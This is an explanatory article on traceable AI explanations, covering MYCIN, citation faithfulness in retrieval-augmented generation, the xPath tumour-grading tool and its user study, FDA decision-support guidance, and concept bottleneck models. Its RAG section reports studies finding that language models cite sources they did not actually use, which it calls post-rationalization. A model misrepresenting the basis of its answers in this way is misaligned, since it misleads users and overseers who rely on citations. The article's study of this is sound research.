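# Hierarchically traceable explanations for AI decisions

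## What it means to trace an AI judgement to its evidence

A hierarchically traceable explanation of an AI system's output lets a person work down in steps from the overall judgement to the findings that produced it, and then to the raw material behind each finding. *xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used the phrase "hierarchically traceable evidence" for a brain-tumour grading tool in which a pathologist can click from a suggested grade down to the tissue slide.

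Suppose a hospital program gives a patient 7 points out of 10 for the risk of returning to hospital within a month, and flags scores of 6 or more as high. The score is the aggregate judgement, the single output that a user sees first, and it forms the top of three levels of explanation. The middle level contains the three findings that add up to the score: worsening kidney function (3 points), missed doses of medication (2) and a recent fall (2). The bottom level contains the entries in the patient's chart that support those findings: two blood tests, a home nurse's note about a full pill box, and a letter from the family doctor that mentions the fall. A doctor who doubts the score can drill down, which means opening the next lower level on demand. If the letter turns out to describe a fall by the patient's husband, the doctor can remove that finding and lower the score to 5, below the threshold,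 instead of having to accept or reject the 7 as a whole.

### Why, how, and details on demand

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections, already had explanations of this kind. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, through if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces the explanations to a debugging command called RULE, which printed the rule in use. The team had the rules translated into English so that physicians could read them too. In 1973 Gorry, a researcher at MIT, argued that a medical program must identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert can correct them. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, which moves up from a question towards the program's top goal, and added HOW, which moves down.

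*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a MYCIN session in which a physician uses both WHY and HOW. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and it shows the relevant rule and the conditions it has already established. When the physician types WHY again, it replies that the category will help determine the organism's identity. The physician then picks one of the established conditions, a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory test on bacteria), and types HOW. The program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered earlier, so the trace ends at information a person entered.

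Two decades later, Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, gave interface designers a rule that suits such trails well: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman had rediscovered the rule in project after project. One of the paper's examples is LifeLines, a display meant to show a patient's history as a compact overview, where clicking on a medication brings up the related visit report, prescription and lab test. Shneiderman's overview shows a whole collection in miniature, but a risk score is a conclusion drawn from a collection, so anything the program ignored in reaching it is missing from the top level.

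Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, argue that a fixed explanation cannot serve every user in a complicated domain, because one short enough to read will omit something that some user needs, and a complete one will make that information hard to find among hundreds of pages. They instead treat an explanation as a path that each user chooses through a space of information.

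### Recorded, estimated and cited links

A path is only as reliable as the links between its levels. There are three kinds of link, and the invented risk score can have one of each.

For the kidney finding, the program subtracts one blood value from another and stores which two tests it used. This is a recorded link, which exists because the system computed the upper item from the lower one and kept track of it. MYCIN kept recorded links in a "history tree", which held every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. The German Environment Agency has used a more recent system of this type, KnowSEC, since 2012 to assess chemicals under European law. *Collaborative decision support and documentation in chemical safety with KnowSEC* (Baumeister, Striffler and colleagues, 2016) describes how the page for a substance shows the final decisions first,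 such as whether the substance is toxic or builds up in living things. Users can unfold the partial decisions, and when they hover over a decision they see the facts responsible for it and the date of each. The system also records who changed what and when. Such a record of the data and processing steps behind an item is its provenance.

A recorded link guarantees that the lower item went into the computation, but not that the item is true. If the physician had typed in the wrong Gram stain, MYCIN's trail would still have correctly led back to that wrong entry. Recorded links also need a program with separate, readable steps. An engineer could log all the arithmetic of a neural network, but the log would show practically every word of the chart feeding into the output, so it would not single out any of them as the evidence.

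Suppose a neural network read the whole chart and reported the second finding, the missed doses, with a probability of 0.9. To learn which entry mattered, an engineer deletes the entries one at a time and runs the network again after each deletion. Without the nurse's note, the probability falls to 0.4. This drop of 0.5 is the note's attribution score, which measures how much one part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, a coloured overlay called a saliency map can use such scores to mark the most influential areas. In both cases, the link is an estimated one, which someone infers afterwards by measuring influence.

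The engineer knows for certain only that this deletion changed this output by this much. That the network concluded from the full pill box that the patient had skipped doses is a guess. Perhaps the network responds to any note by a home nurse, because patients with home nurses are sicker. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats any interpretation of evidence from inside or around a model as a hypothesis about the role of that evidence, and the actual role may differ.

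The third finding comes from a language model, which writes that the patient fell at home in March and attaches a reference to the family doctor's letter. This is a cited link, meaning one that the system states in its output. It is very useful because it gives the doctor a place to look, and reading one letter takes a minute. But the model generated the reference in the same way as the sentence, and nothing in that process ensures that the sentence came from the letter.

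### Faithfulness and support

Checking a cited link can mean checking for faithfulness or for support. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Evidence supports a claim if it gives good reason to believe the claim, whether or not the model used that evidence.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with a question about the capital of Germany. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. In the example, one of the documents says Berlin is the capital, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites it. The source is true and relevant, but the model may not have used it. It may have learned the answer in training, so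 that it would have given the same answer without any documents, and added the citation because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A reader can't detect it from the answer, because a model that did use the document would have written the same text.

Their definition makes the hidden part explicit. Let $s$ be a statement and $A$ the set of documents that the system retrieved. A citation of document $a_j$ for $s$ is faithful if

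1. $a_j$ belongs to $A$,
2. $a_j$ supports $s$, and
3. $a_j$ had a causal effect on $s$.

This definition makes support part of faithfulness. The wider literature on explanation usually uses "faithfulness" to mean only something like the third condition. That narrower sense is useful because support and faithfulness can fail separately. A model can also be influenced by a document that does not contain the claim, and citing that document would be faithful in the narrower sense but would not support the claim.

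Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources. Wallat and colleagues class those citations as unfaithful by design, however well they support the text. When the model writes citations along with the answer, their faithfulness has to be tested, and in Wallat and colleagues' experiment up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated that experiment on a much smaller open model and added a control that the original lacked. The model answered a question from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. The experimenters then copied four words of the answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and had cited an article on Ledger. After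 the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Without the four words, the passage was not cited for that sentence, so the words account for the whole effect. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

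These rates don't measure the share of all citations that are unfaithful, because the test catches only citations that follow matching words. A model that answered from memory and then picked the best-fitting source would pass every time. Still, the result agrees with the findings of *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) on another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Van Dort and Heuss swapped internal activations between runs to locate the components that determine whether the model adds a citation. They concluded that the decision relies heavily on shallow cues, such as a match between the names in the answer and in the document.

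For a simple fact such as a capital city, it seems enough that the cited source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues argue that in law or medicine the documents are complex and support is hard to check, so users fall back on assuming that the system drew on what it cites. Moreover, someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next hundred patients needs to know what its outputs depend on, and checking that a source supports one statement doesn't establish this.

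### Where a trace can fail

The rule that combines the findings into the risk score can be wrong. It might give too many points for the kidneys at 3, or it might count one problem twice if the missed doses made the kidneys worse. The score of 7 can then be wrong even if every finding and every link below it is correct. MYCIN's trail gave little help with such errors. The program could print any rule, but *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* acknowledges that it lacked the "support knowledge" that would explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions.

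A finding can be wrong on its own, as with the husband's fall. Drilling down is best at exposing this kind of error, because the doctor can compare the finding with the entry and see that they don't match.

The link can be wrong even when the finding is right. For example, the patient did fall, but the reference opens the wrong letter, or a letter the model never used. Sometimes a link is missing where the reader most needs it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in a novel lies in a coma. The model's answer has citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" (the book's title), but none on the answer itself, "three months".

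An explanation can also have an omission, which is relevant evidence that the system missed or left out, so no link leads to it. If the chart also holds a scanned letter from another hospital about a recent heart attack, and the program cannot read scans, a doctor could open every level under the 7, confirm every entry, and become more confident in a score that is too low. To discover the letter, the doctor would have to search the chart without starting from the score, or the program would have to report that it skipped a file.

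### Global and local explanations

Gu and colleagues explain a layered judgement in two parts. A global explanation covers how the findings combine into the overall judgement, and a local explanation covers how the system arrived at one finding. For the risk score, the table of points and the threshold of 6 belong to the global explanation, while the nurse's note is part of the local explanation for the missed doses.

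Most writers distinguish global from local explanations differently. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), a global explanation describes how the whole model works and a local one accounts for a single output. By that definition, everything under this patient's 7, including the addition, is local, and only the table that applies to all patients is global. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) uses the same division and holds that physicians must rely on local explanations, while scientists generally favour global ones. With a layered system, physicians need some of both, because a correct finding can still be added into a faulty total. MYCIN offered both. Physicians could ask how it decides in general that an organism is a streptococcus, or how it had reached a conclusion about a particular organism. Scott and colleagues explain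 that the program distinguished the two questions by whether the physician had typed a label such as ORGANISM-1.

### The legal demand for a reviewable basis

Physicians are responsible for acting on a program's advice, and whether US law treats the program as a medical device depends partly on whether they can check that advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for clinicians is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria, the fourth of which is that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance recommends what amounts to a layered display, with the most decision-relevant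 information first and more detail available as appropriate. It also recommends that the output identify missing or corrupted inputs, which addresses at least one kind of omission.

Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the output against its evidence. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, illustrates the boundary with a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program, but a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion.

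The FDA's test is mostly about support, meaning whether clinicians can judge a recommendation for themselves. The FDA considers an account of how the logic applied to the patient helpful, but it does not require proof that the account is faithful. Any software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so a program that grades tumours from tissue slides is still a device even if a pathologist can trace every grade to a single cell.

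## A tumour-grading system with three levels of evidence

xPath, which a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, first described in a 2020 preprint, suggests a grade for a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. Medicine had already given this judgement its levels. A pathologist looks for certain features under the microscope, and guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO) turn those features into a grade.

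Gu, Liang and colleagues began the work reported in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (journal version, 2023) by interviewing four pathologists who examine meningiomas every week. The pathologists wanted to see the evidence for each finding where it appears on the slide, and to overrule the software when it was wrong. xPath takes a role that trainees sometimes have, marking suspicious areas for a senior pathologist to check.

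### How pathologists grade a meningioma

Meningiomas are the most common primary brain tumours in adults. *Meningioma Grading beyond Histopathology* reports that 80.1% of those in a US registry were grade 1, 18.3% grade 2 and 1.5% grade 3. Grade 1 tumours return in 7–25% of cases, grade 2 in 29–52% and grade 3 in 50–94%. Surgery or radiation alone can be enough for a grade 1 tumour, while higher grades often need both. Grading a tumour too high therefore leads to needless treatment, and grading it too low delays treatment the patient needs.

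After surgery, a laboratory cuts the tumour into thin slices, stains them and mounts them on glass slides, usually eight to twelve per patient. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin, shows the general structure of the tissue. A second stain, Ki-67, helps pathologists find dividing cells. A scanner can turn each slide into an image of roughly 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, in which a mitosis (a dividing cell) is about 90 pixels across.

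The number of mitoses is the most important criterion. Pathologists count them in ten neighbouring high-power fields, each the area visible at 400-fold magnification. Four to 19 mitoses give grade 2, and 20 or more give grade 3. A tumour also reaches grade 2 if it has invaded brain tissue, or if it shows at least three of five features: crowded cells, clusters of small cells, enlarged nucleoli (dense spots inside the cell nuclei), dead tissue, and "sheeting" (loss of the usual whorled pattern). A few rare subtypes determine the grade by themselves.

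One of the four pathologists told Gu and colleagues that when a tumour has no obvious signs of malignancy, searching every slide for mitoses takes a few hours. Pathologists also disagree with one another, partly because the guideline does not specify which ten fields to count or how large a nucleolus must be to be considered enlarged. Two pathologists may therefore count in different parts of the same tumour.

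### From the suggested grade to the slide

The top level of xPath shows the suggested grade above a list of eight criteria, with an arrow pointing to the criterion that decided the grade. In one example, the software has found 12 mitoses in ten fields, so it suggests grade 2 and the arrow points to the mitotic count. A coloured bar beside each criterion is red for a confirmed abnormality, green for a confirmed normal result, orange for anything unconfirmed or uncertain, and grey if the criterion does not apply.

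Clicking on a criterion opens the middle level, a list of small image patches. For mitoses, each patch comes with the model's probability, a confidence level that xPath derives from that probability, and a saliency map. Clicking on a patch opens the bottom level, the original slide at that spot. Three nested boxes mark the high-power field, the patch and the cell, and the pathologist can zoom in or look at the surrounding area. Pathologists who want to look beyond the listed patches can use a heatmap of the whole slide, which shows where detections are dense.

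The preprint by Gu and colleagues describes how xPath counts mitoses. xPath cuts the slide into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and discards those that are nearly white. It then moves a window of 240 by 240 pixels across each patch in steps of 120 pixels, and a neural network estimates the probability that each window contains a mitosis. Any window with a probability above 0.78 counts as a detection. Because the windows overlap, xPath merges neighbouring detections to avoid counting a cell twice. Finally, it finds the block of two by five high-power fields with the most detections and uses the count from that block in the grading rule.

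The links from the grade down to the window are all recorded, but the link provided by the saliency map is estimated. Grad-CAM++ produces the map by estimating which parts of the image supported the network's "mitosis" output. Some of the maps were poor, highlighting areas scattered across the whole patch or a spot away from the mitosis that a pathologist had marked. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, which indicated whether a patch contained a mitosis but not where. Even so, one participant worked out from the maps that the model was probably mistaking neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, for mitoses.

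Pathologists can approve a patch, decline it or mark it as uncertain with one click. They can also right-click on a criterion to mark the whole criterion as "found", "not found" or "uncertain". xPath updates the grade immediately after either change because a simple rule connects the levels. Few neural networks that process a whole slide in one pass could support such corrections.

A pathologist should trust the middle level more for some criteria than for others. Most of the test results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of real examples that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

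| Criterion | How xPath looks for it | Result on test images | Effect under the WHO rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitotic count | Neural network | F1 0.755 | Grade 2 from 4, grade 3 from 20 |
| Brain invasion | Density of nuclei | Not tested | Grade 2 |
| Crowded cells | Neural network counts nuclei | 12.08% average error | One of the five features |
| Small cells | Patches with the most nuclei | Not tested | One of the five features |
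| Enlarged nucleoli | Neural network | F1 0.763 | One of the five features |
| Dead tissue | Neural network | F1 0.904 | One of the five features |
| Sheeting | Neural network | F1 0.946 | One of the five features |
| Ki-67 index | Neural network counts stained and unstained nuclei | 29.36% average error | None alone, but helps to confirm mitoses |

The detector for brain invasion is crude. It labels a patch as tumour if it contains more than 55 nuclei and as brain if it contains 10 to 55, and the pathologist checks the map for places where tumour extends into brain. Gu and colleagues had planned to test this detector and the one for small cells in the user study, but participants could not tell small-cell clusters from inflammation without further stains, and most found it faster to judge brain invasion by eye. xPath leaves out the rare subtypes because Gu and colleagues considered them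 easy for a pathologist to recognise.

The four F1 scores are probably optimistic. All the images came from 30 slides at one medical centre. Gu and colleagues kept training and test patches in separate regions, but not necessarily on separate slides. Another hospital's stain or scanner can also make the same kind of cell look quite different.

### How one cell can change the grade

Let $m$ be the number of mitoses in the ten fields and $k$ the number of the five features present. Leaving out the subtypes, the rule is

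$$
\text{grade} =
\begin{cases}
3 & \text{if } m \ge 20,\\
2 & \text{if } 4 \le m \le 19,\ \text{or } k \ge 3,\ \text{or the tumour invades the brain},\\
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

A tumour gets the highest grade that any criterion supports, so one false finding can raise the grade, but removing it lowers the grade only if no other finding supports the higher one. In the example with 12 mitoses, a pathologist would have to decline nine of them to bring the count down to 3. Even then, the tumour would stay at grade 2 if it had invaded the brain.

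Near a threshold, a single cell decides. Gu and colleagues describe a case in which the pathologist had checked the software's detections and the count stood at 19, one short of grade 3. The pathologist kept searching, found five more and added them: "this is grade 3". With a count of 7, participants simply stopped and reported grade 2. (The rule requires all the mitoses to lie in the same ten fields, and the account leaves open whether the extra five did.)

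An F1 score of 0.755 means that counts like this 19 will often be wrong. The score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$, the share of detections that are real, and recall $R$, the share of real mitoses that the model detects:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.
$$

Many pairs of $P$ and $R$ give 0.755, so suppose for simplicity that both equal 0.755, and take a tumour with exactly 20 mitoses in the chosen fields. On average the model finds 15 of them, misses 5, and adds about 5 false detections. The screen shows 20, which is correct only because the errors cancel out, and xPath suggests grade 3. A careful pathologist then opens every patch and declines the 5 false ones. The count falls to 15 and the grade falls to 2, which is wrong.

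Checking the patches can only remove detections, so it corrects overcounting but not undercounting. On these assumptions, a tumour needs about 27 real mitoses before the verified detections alone reach 20. Tumours with 20 to 26 would therefore tend to be graded one grade too low unless the pathologist also searched outside the boxes. The case of 19 plus 5 fits these assumptions well, since the model had found 79% of the mitoses if all 24 were real.

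False detections may be a bigger problem on ordinary tissue than in the test. Mitoses made up 4% of the test images (336 of 8,223), and they are much rarer than that in most meningiomas. If the model raises false alarms at the same rate on ordinary tissue, a larger share of its boxes will be wrong. Choosing the block of fields with the most detections makes this worse, because a cluster of false alarms makes a block more likely to be chosen. However, a fixed way of choosing the fields does remove one reason two pathologists get different counts.

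### Twelve pathology professionals try it

Gu and colleagues tested xPath with twelve pathology professionals from three US medical centres. Eight were residents, two were fellows and two were fully qualified specialists, and they averaged a little over four years of experience. Each graded one case with ASAP, an ordinary slide viewer without AI, and one to four cases with xPath. They worked remotely in sessions of about 70 minutes, and the order of the two systems varied.

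A full meningioma case takes an average resident about an hour, so Gu and colleagues built smaller ones. For each case, they cut two squares of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels from scanned slides, which is less than a fifth of the area of one full-size slide. An expert chose the squares to include the regions needed for the diagnosis. The test set had six cases, two of each grade.

With the viewer, participants graded 7 of 12 cases correctly (58%), four too low and one too high. With xPath, they graded 17 of 20 correctly (85%) and three too low. Gu and colleagues conclude that participants graded more accurately with xPath, but they report no significance test for this comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12, so a gap this large could plausibly arise by chance. That p-value is likely too low, because the test treats the decisions as independent when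 several came from the same people.

The unequal number of cases per participant also introduces a bias. Six participants graded one case with xPath, five graded two, and one graded four, a fifth of the total. Gu and colleagues explain that some participants learned the system faster and were better at examining the evidence. These participants therefore have more weight in the xPath result than in the viewer result, where everyone counts equally.

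All three errors with xPath occurred because the software had missed features that would have raised the grade, and the participants spent most of their effort on the evidence it did show. One said they "got caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgot to look at the whole case. Another said that with more time they would have looked at every area, but they "just went to the areas that the system suggested". The participants were using the hierarchy as intended, to check the evidence, but checking the evidence shown doesn't reveal what the software has missed.

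Boxes can also affect how people judge the tissue outside them. One participant pointed at an area the software had marked, then at a similar unmarked area, and wondered whether to call the second one positive too.

Stopping early is sometimes right. One participant saw a very high mitotic count and said "I'm done". Under the rule, this is correct for a confirmed grade 3, because no other finding can change the grade. Stopping at grade 2 is riskier, because another part of the slide may still contain a region with 20 mitoses.

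Participants averaged 7 minutes 13 seconds per case with xPath, 1 minute 17 seconds longer than with the viewer (p = 0.050). They examined slides in their usual way and then also checked the software's evidence. Yet they reported less effort with xPath. One explained that without it you spend a lot of time "crawling around the slide" in search of mitoses. Checking a patch is plausibly less tiring than searching, even when it takes longer overall.

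The mean effort reported for xPath is 0.91, which is impossible on the 1-to-7 scale that Gu and colleagues describe. Both the preprint and the journal version give this figure. It may be a misprint, or the scale may have started at 0. On a separate question about whether the system reduced the workload, xPath scored 5.83 and the viewer 2.17, so xPath probably did take less effort than the viewer.

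Participants also rated the parts of xPath for helpfulness, from 1 to 7. The list of criteria scored highest at 6.50, followed by the list of patches and the approve and decline buttons, both at 6.00. The saliency map got 5.17, the confidence level 3.92 and the probability 3.83. People rated the parts that let them look at tissue and correct a finding higher than the parts that described the model's state. Layout accounted for some of this difference, because the probabilities were in small print and one participant had hardly noticed them.

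None of this isolates the effect of traceability. The viewer had no AI, so an advantage for xPath could come from the suggested grade, the marked cells, the hierarchy that connects them, or a combination. Testing the hierarchy itself would require at least one more group, with the same grade and models but no way to drill down. Neither version of the article reports how often xPath's suggested grade was correct on its own, which would also be useful to know. If the software alone had graded 90% of the cases correctly, the participants would have lowered its accuracy.

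The choice of cases also limits the result. A third of the test cases were grade 3, compared with 1.5% of meningiomas in the US registry. An expert had also picked the squares beforehand, which left participants with hardly any of the usual searching. Seven of the twelve participants said they would rather use a microscope than a screen, but Gu and colleagues did not compare xPath with a microscope.

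### Changes the designers recommend

Several of Gu and colleagues' recommendations for other medical systems restate this system's design. They recommend showing at the top level how the criteria combine, letting users trace each finding to its evidence, and keeping the other criteria in view while the user concentrates on one. Their observations support the last recommendation, because participants usually began with a single criterion, most often mitoses, and consulted others when it did not settle the grade.

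Participants said they would rather decline false detections than miss real ones, so Gu and colleagues recommend that such a system show too many candidates by default, and perhaps give users a slider for its sensitivity. This trades precision for recall, which makes sense when people are good at removing false detections and bad at noticing what the system missed. However, users would have more patches to check, in a system that was already slower than the viewer.

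A second proposal is to make doctors look over the slide and give a brief assessment before they see any AI results. This would address the three errors directly, because doctors would search the slide before there were any boxes to distract them. It would also reverse the order in xPath, which shows the suggested grade first. A third proposal is to cross-check with independent evidence. If the Ki-67 slide shows many dividing cells in an area where the mitosis detector has marked none, the pathologist has a reason to look there. Participants did use Ki-67 to cross-check, mainly to confirm the areas that xPath had recommended.

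Gu and colleagues also want explanations to include the reason for a finding as well as its location, for example that a cell counts as a mitosis because its boundary is jagged. They did not build this. Such a reason would be harder to verify than a box on a slide, because a network could have used some other property of the same cell.

### Criteria that are not on the slide

In 2021 the WHO added genetic criteria to its classification of brain tumours. A mutation in the TERT promoter (the stretch of DNA that controls the TERT gene's activity), or the loss of both copies of CDKN2A or CDKN2B, is now enough to make a meningioma grade 3. Gu and colleagues list these criteria in an appendix, but xPath does not compute them. If a tumour has two mitoses, a TERT promoter mutation and no other suspicious features, xPath therefore grades it 1 when it is grade 3 under the WHO criteria. A pathologist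 could check every criterion xPath used, find each one correct, and still give the tumour a grade that is two levels too low.

Adding the missing branch would not be difficult. xPath already marks unconfirmed criteria with an orange bar, and a genetic criterion could stay orange until a laboratory result arrives. The branch would end at a laboratory report instead of a place on the slide, so the pathologist could check that the report belongs to the right patient but could not inspect the mutation by eye.

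The preprint lists papillary and rhabdoid forms, two of the rare subtypes, as sufficient for grade 3. *The Wnt signaling networks in higher-grade meningiomas* reports that, under the 2021 classification, these forms no longer qualify as grade 3 unless the tumour also meets one of the defining criteria.

The grading rules are still changing. *Meningioma*, a review of new diagnostic methods, reports that an expert consortium called cIMPACT-NOW has since proposed that a tumour which looks like grade 1 should count as grade 2 if it has lost the 1p arm of chromosome 1 and also has either a loss on chromosome 22 or a harmful variant of the NF2 gene. *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5* reports that the same update contains a standard interpretation of brain invasion, and notes that the consortium does not speak for the WHO.

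These revisions were made because appearance under the microscope predicts the course of the disease only moderately well. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* notes that some grade 1 tumours return aggressively, and groupings based on chemical marks on the DNA predict recurrence better than the grade does. Researchers have therefore built scores that combine the two kinds of evidence. In one by Driver and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Molecular and Genetic Analysis on the Treatment of Patients*, 4 to 19 mitoses give one point, 20 or more give two, and each genetic loss on a set list adds one. Grade 3 requires four points. The participant who went from 19 mitoses to 24 would have added a single point, and the tumour could not have reached grade 3 without genetic losses.

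This kind of points system suits a traceable display as well as the WHO rule does, because it is still a short sum in which each term has a source. It would also be less sensitive to the mitosis detector's errors, which could change the total by at most two points.

### Later pathology systems

xPath needed a separate detector for each criterion and a guideline to combine them. More recent systems use language models to decide where to look and what to conclude, so they can handle many diseases, but they give up the fixed rule between the levels.

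*A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology* (Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called SlideSeek. A supervising language model receives a small overview of the slide, forms hypotheses, and sends other models to chosen coordinates and magnifications. PathChat+, a model trained on pathology images and text, describes what is visible there. The supervisor revises its plan until it judges the evidence sufficient, then passes up to ten regions to PathChat+, which gives a diagnosis and two alternatives. Another model writes a report that links each finding to a region of the slide.

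The coordinates that SlideSeek visited and the regions it passed to PathChat+ are recorded links. The connections in the report are cited links, because a language model wrote them after the diagnosis was made. A pathologist can check them for support but not for faithfulness. In xPath, a pathologist can work out the effect of removing one mitosis, but to find the effect of removing one region here, they would have to run PathChat+ again on the other nine.

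SlideSeek and xPath also miss evidence for different reasons. xPath scans all the tissue, so the cells it misses are ones that a model examined and failed to recognise. SlideSeek looked at an average of about 47 regions per slide, only 12 of them at high magnification, whereas the slides contained about 1,020 regions of tissue at 20-fold magnification. Most of the evidence it misses at high magnification will therefore be in regions it never opened. A map of the visited regions would at least show a pathologist where to search next.

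On 150 slides with 52 different diagnoses, SlideSeek's first diagnosis was correct in 82.7% of the 127 cases it labelled high-confidence and in 65.2% of the other 23. The confidence label is therefore somewhat useful, but about one in six high-confidence diagnoses was wrong. Chen and colleagues tested the system on existing slides and did not study pathologists using it, so they could not observe errors like the three that Gu and colleagues traced to the boxes.

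Systems from autumn 2026 address specific gaps. *SlideBank* (2026) stores the selected image regions with their descriptions and coordinates, so that a user can inspect them and the system can reuse them for several questions about one slide. It also cites a benchmark, EviPathBench, in which models were much worse at finding the diagnostic regions than at reasoning about regions that someone had already chosen. If that holds generally, the weakest part of a trace is the search for regions, which comes before the first link. *PlanPath* (2026) extends the search from one slide to all of a patient's slides, which is closer to real grading than the cut-down cases in the xPath study. *PathLoop* (2026) checks the evidence from each region against a pathology knowledge base, which can expose a lack of support but cannot show whether the explanation is faithful.

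Pathologists at Peking Union Medical College Hospital reviewed this kind of system in July 2026. According to a press release about the review, TranSpread's *Intelligent agents chart a new path for pathology* (2026), they consider uncertain evidence tracing one of the main barriers to clinical use and found that most studies had tested question answering or narrow diagnostic tasks instead of a complete diagnosis.

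## Models that reach a judgement through readable findings

xPath takes its rule for turning findings into a grade from a written guideline. Most judgements have no such guideline, but a developer can train a model to learn the rule from examples. The judgement remains traceable if the model has to compute it from findings that a person can read.

### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design of this kind for modern neural networks. A network $g$ turns an input $x$, such as an X-ray, into a short list of numbers, one for each concept that people in the field already use. A second function $f$ computes the output from those numbers alone:

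$$
\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).
$$

The hats mark predictions of the true values $c$ and $y$. Koh and colleagues build such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept. During training, they penalise the difference between each unit's output and the value a human annotator gave for that concept.

Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3. From one X-ray, $g$ reads a joint-space narrowing of 1, bone spurs of 3 and calcification of 1, and $f$ is a weighted sum:

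$$
\hat y = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.8,
$$

which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that concept to 0. The model runs $f$ again and gets $0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6$, which rounds to grade 1. Nobody had to retrain anything, and the radiologist can see that the spur alone accounted for the difference of 1.2.

The link from the grade to the concepts is recorded. The trace is worse below the concepts because $g$ is an ordinary neural network. To find out which part of the X-ray led to the 3, the radiologist would need an estimated link, such as a saliency map.

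Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 examples of knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists had graded, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the models in three ways:

- *Independent*: $f$ learns from the human annotations, and $g$ learns separately to predict them.
- *Sequential*: $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its predictions.
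- *Joint*: both learn at once, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy matters compared with accuracy on the final task.

The bottleneck models graded knees at least as accurately as an ordinary network, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 to 0.435, compared with 0.441. They did worse on birds, misidentifying the species 19.9% to 24.3% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The results probably differ because radiologists use these same knee concepts to assign the grade, whereas a list of attributes may leave out something that distinguishes two similar birds.

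The bottleneck also made the bird models rely less on the background. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' error stayed below 50%.

Koh and colleagues simulated a user's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Real users would probably gain less, since they make mistakes and have to decide which concepts to check. The knee test used a fixed order worked out beforehand on other data. The bird test used a random order and needed several corrections to produce a large gain. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still noted the lack of a principled approach to such corrections.

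Koh and colleagues trained one knee model jointly with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave concept accuracy very little weight. As a result, the model's concept values did not measure what their labels named, and its predictions got slightly worse when those values were replaced with the true ones.

### A retinal map and a lung-nodule network

The readable level can also be a picture. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes two networks applied to three-dimensional retinal scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The first network labels every point of a scan with one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. The second receives only the resulting tissue map and recommends one of four referrals, from urgent to observation only.

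The first network learned from 877 scans, and people had outlined the tissue on only about three of the 128 slices in each. The second learned from 14,884 scans with known outcomes. On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they saw the same scans without other information. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%, so using the readable map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

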